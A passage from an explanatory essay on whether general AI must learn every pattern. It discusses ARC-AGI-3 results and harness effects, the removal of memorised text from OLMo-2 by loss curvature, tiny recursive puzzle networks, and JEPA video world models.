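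Their measure also changes which omissions count as harmful. A learner that never considers large parities has fewer hypotheses to search, so it may learn ordinary skills faster and score higher. It loses only if some useful task depends on a large parity. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their definition but leave "utility" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates. If utility means economic value, a single valuable task could outweigh thousands of common ones. If it means social agreement, a pattern that nobody has noticed yet would not qualify, because nobody could have agreed that it is useful.

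## Evidence from AI systems in use

A system could be broadly competent without learning everything, but the designers of current AI systems disagree about what it can skip. Companies that build the largest language models leave out as little as they can and keep adding data and computing power. Some researchers would drop stored facts and keep the ability to reason. Others, including LeCun, would drop sensory detail that no model could predict.

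### Large models in unfamiliar games

As language models grow and train on more text, they learn more of its rare patterns, and the newest models work across many fields. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI calls that model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, the world's best model at using a computer. These are the company's own claims, and they concern subjects people have written about at length.

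ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests how models cope with something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep the games varied, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate programs.

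The score for each completed level depends on how many moves the player needed:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{moves in the human baseline}}{\text{moves by the AI}}\right)^2 ,$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

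When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to the Foundation's revised April report. A player could earn that score by finishing only the easy first level of every game, in about 3.7 times as many moves as the baseline. Scores then rose quickly. Blogger Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra.

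ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of cutting them off.

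| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. Sol also scores higher when it keeps its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% with the extra settings in OpenAI's own test. In the same article, François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

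Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so it had learned the same patterns, but the harnesses differed in how much of its earlier work it could use. A learner that works in steps needs its earlier results, and a model that loses most of its reasoning after every move has few of them. A low score on the Standard harness can therefore reflect poor note-keeping as well as a failure to find the rules of a game.

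### What the scores show about generality

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to get by trial and error, because every wasted move lowers the score. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the positions of objects and the effects of controls, and wrote its plans in it. These results are strong evidence that a model trained mostly on existing data can find new rules from little experience.

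However, people can find the rules of all these games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what the Foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The selection removed games whose patterns nearly everyone would miss, so a perfect score can't refute LeCun's objection that humans fail to notice whole domains of structure.

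The games are also deterministic, have fixed goals, and require no facts about the world, so a model could play them perfectly without having learned any medicine or contract law. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence.

Another problem is that companies can train models on similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use static puzzles about coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbers for the colours, though the testers' instructions hadn't mentioned them. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the private games different from the public ones, but a model can still practise exploring small grid worlds.

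The Decoder describes some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says he would expect these results if Opus 5 had been trained on that genre of game, though his test can't identify the data Anthropic used. If he is right, Opus 5 still learned something that carries over to unseen games, but to a narrower range of them than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests.

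In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that large models reason reliably only where their training data cover the subject well and where something can check their answers. They think human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way, and they say the field still needs methods for separating reasoning from knowledge. They published this in January, before scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped. Astra's success in games that require no specialised knowledge counts against a strict version of the claim, unless practice on similar games supplied the relevant knowledge.

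### Removing memorised text from a trained model

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would give up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. It would look up facts when it needed them. He thinks current models remember their training data too well, and that people benefit from being bad at memorising because it forces them to look for general patterns.

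This could work only if a network can reason without the parts that store its facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two can be separated in OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move in a particular direction. Moving the weights in some directions raises the loss a little on almost every text, while moving them in others raises it a lot on one memorised passage and hardly at all on anything else. If a direction has a hundred times the usual curvature on one passage in a million and none on the rest, its average curvature is a ten-thousandth of that of a direction with the usual curvature on every passage.

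The researchers used this difference as follows:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and estimate the average curvature of each direction in its weights.
2. Rank the directions from highest to lowest curvature.
3. In selected weight matrices in three of the model's layers, keep the top directions that together account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.
4. Test the edited model without any further training.

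Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that the edited model kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
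| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, an extra loss of about 0.26 bits per token. That increase is more than four times the reduction in loss that O'Connor and Andreas's model got from distant text, yet logical reasoning hardly declined.

The results support part of Karpathy's idea. A model that has forgotten some facts can still answer questions about a text it is given, so looking facts up can substitute for remembering them. Rare facts were forgotten most, as one would expect if they make up the long tail. Accuracy barely changed on some common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the heads of companies.

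Mathematics is a problem for this idea. In one example, the edited model followed the same steps as the original on a word problem about sheep, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some arithmetic, or that exact calculation may depend on specialised directions that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, curvature separates directions by how widely they are used, and some of the rarely used ones are still used for reasoning. A calculator could do the sum, but other precise skills may be harder to replace.

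Merullo and colleagues also edited a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, so their experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to reason without first learning the facts. Similarly, a child may need many particular sums to learn addition, even if they can forget most of them later. The edit didn't reduce the knowledge in the other 29 layers, and the researchers warn that deleted memories may return with further training. They raise the possibility of training smaller models that specialise in reasoning, but they didn't try it.

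### Very small networks on puzzles

Researchers have trained much smaller networks that never learned facts about the world. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*. It has only two layers and about seven million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the large language model DeepSeek R1. It makes up for its size by applying those layers repeatedly. The network keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles per round for up to 16 rounds, so an input can pass through the equivalent of 672 layers.

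The model solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 such puzzles, and 85.3% of a set of large mazes. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the two static predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Of two large models, DeepSeek R1 scored 15.8% and 1.3% on these tests, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0%. Adding layers made the small network worse at Sudoku, probably because it memorised more of its few training examples.

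These networks are far from general. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each type of puzzle, and the design that did best at Sudoku scored 0% on the mazes. The training also relied on human knowledge of what to ignore. She gave the network 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle, with the colours exchanged or the grid turned, flipped or shifted, so that it learned to ignore these differences.

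In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a public version of the model also depends on the identifier it receives for each puzzle, which it has learned to associate with that puzzle's rule. It solved 40% of the puzzles with the right identifiers and none with blank or random ones, even though it still received the grids. They suggest that the identifier may act as a key to a stored program for that puzzle. If so, a network of this kind has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve it.

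The network's repeated cycles also contributed less than its design suggests. It got 38.25% of the puzzles right after the first cycle and 40.5% after the fourth. Running it on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking the most common answer helped much more. With a single attempt, it got only 29.25% right. The repetition may matter more while the network is learning than when it answers.

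CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle's examples. Over about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card, it applies a simplicity prior by searching for a short description of the examples, which it uses to fill in the missing answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. But the parameter count understates what the system starts with, because its designers built in the assumption that rotating or recolouring a puzzle leaves its rule unchanged.

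In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the separate answer and notes with a single state. Parts of this state change quickly and parts slowly, and the answer is read only from the slow parts. This design raised the published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2. Large models score much higher, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The small networks still show that some reasoning needs very little stored knowledge, at least when designers choose the type of problem and supply suitable examples. A cognitive core would also have to recognise what type of problem it faced.

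### Ignoring what cannot be predicted

A video of a street contains thousands of moving leaves, and a model trained to predict every pixel has to spend capacity on them. Earlier experiments on images found that the components with the most pixel variance can be the least useful for recognising objects. LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder, which turns a piece of video into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor. Training minimises the distance between the predicted representation of a hidden or future piece *y* and its actual representation:

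$$\text{loss} = \left\lVert\, \text{predictor}(\text{encoder}(x)) - \text{encoder}(y) \,\right\rVert^2 ,$$

where *x* is the visible piece. The network never has to reconstruct the pixels. If the encoder leaves the leaves out of the representation, the predictor can't be wrong about them.

An encoder could also bring the loss to zero by leaving everything out and giving the same numbers for every video. Researchers call this collapse, and JEPA designs need some way to prevent it. One is to require the representations to vary. Suppose a ball rolls steadily past a tree whose leaves flicker at random, and the encoder sums up each frame in a single number,

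$$r = a \times \text{ball} + b \times \text{leaves}, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1 ,$$

where the ball's position and the state of the leaves each have a variance of one. The predictor can get the ball right but can't beat an average guess for the leaves, so its expected squared error is *b*². The lowest loss comes from setting *b* to zero and encoding only the ball.

The training rule for JEPA-style networks favours predictable patterns, even when they aren't useful. Vlad Sobal and colleagues showed this in 2022 with videos of a dot moving in front of distracting noise. The networks ignored the noise and tracked the dot when the noise changed at every step, but they failed to track it when the noise stayed the same throughout a video, because a fixed background is the easiest thing to predict.

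The requirement to vary can also make an encoder represent noise it would otherwise ignore. If the encoder in the example had to produce two independent numbers, each with a variance of one, it would have to encode the leaves as well, since the scene contains nothing else. Something like this may have happened in LeWorldModel, a JEPA with about 15 million parameters that Lucas Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, published in 2026. It learned several simulated control tasks from pixels and planned up to 48 times faster than models built on large pre-trained vision networks. But it did relatively poorly on one of the simplest tasks, moving between two rooms. The researchers suspect that this world had too little variety to fill the representation.

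The largest test so far is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, along with the arms' movements. To plan, it takes a picture of the goal and predicts the representation that each of many possible movements would lead to. It makes the first movement of the best plan, then looks again and plans again. In two laboratories that hadn't contributed any training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%.

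These are simple tasks, and the researchers helped the robot by supplying pictures of intermediate goals for picking up and placing objects. They also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked. When it only had to grasp the box, the robot succeeded a quarter of the time. A successor, V-JEPA 2.1, released in March 2026, was trained to keep more local detail, and its developers reported that grasping improved by 20 percentage points. The original network had probably dropped some of the detail needed for grasping.

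JEPA networks also learn some basic physics. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier version on pairs of videos in which one video contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one benchmark, the network's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Networks that predicted pixels did much worse. On a harder benchmark, the JEPA was right only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

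So far, this evidence concerns seeing and moving. A JEPA trained on video can't prove a theorem or explain a contract, and Assran and colleagues had to connect V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. A model that ignores unpredictable detail may be a good component of a general system, but these experiments don't test whether ignoring such detail is enough to produce general intelligence.

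### Comparing systems that differ in many ways

Astra, the Tiny Recursive Model and V-JEPA 2 differ in their data, computing power, training methods and tools as well as in the patterns they learn, so Astra's higher scores don't show that broad knowledge is necessary for reasoning. A smaller model with less knowledge might do as well if a company spent as much on training it. A tiny network's success at Sudoku also doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary, because people chose the puzzles and prepared the examples.

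Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generation model, on the same robot. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, and Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. Predicting representations instead of pixels probably accounts for much of the difference in speed. But the models also differed in size and pre-training, either of which could have affected how often they succeeded.

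Human knowledge can also enter through the tools. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers wrote after studying three of the public games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Someone who saw only the first result might credit the model with an ability that the researchers had built into the harness.

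A few of the experiments hold almost everything fixed. Astra played the same games under both official harnesses, so the difference in scores isolates the value of keeping and condensing its reasoning. Glass and colleagues gave their network and the Tiny Recursive Model the same data, number of parameters and amount of computation, so they could attribute a gain of 3.8 points on Sudoku mostly to the design. Merullo and colleagues compared a model with an edited copy of itself. Only this last comparison removes a class of learned patterns, and it does so after training.

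A more direct test of the cognitive core would be to train two models of the same size on the same text and stop one from memorising facts. Linxi Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this in 2025. They trained language models to fetch facts from a database and excluded those facts from the training loss, so memorising them did not lower the loss. The models stated facts more accurately than ordinary models of the same size and did about as well on standard tests of language understanding. But they had only a few hundred million parameters, too few for the kind of reasoning Karpathy wants to preserve.
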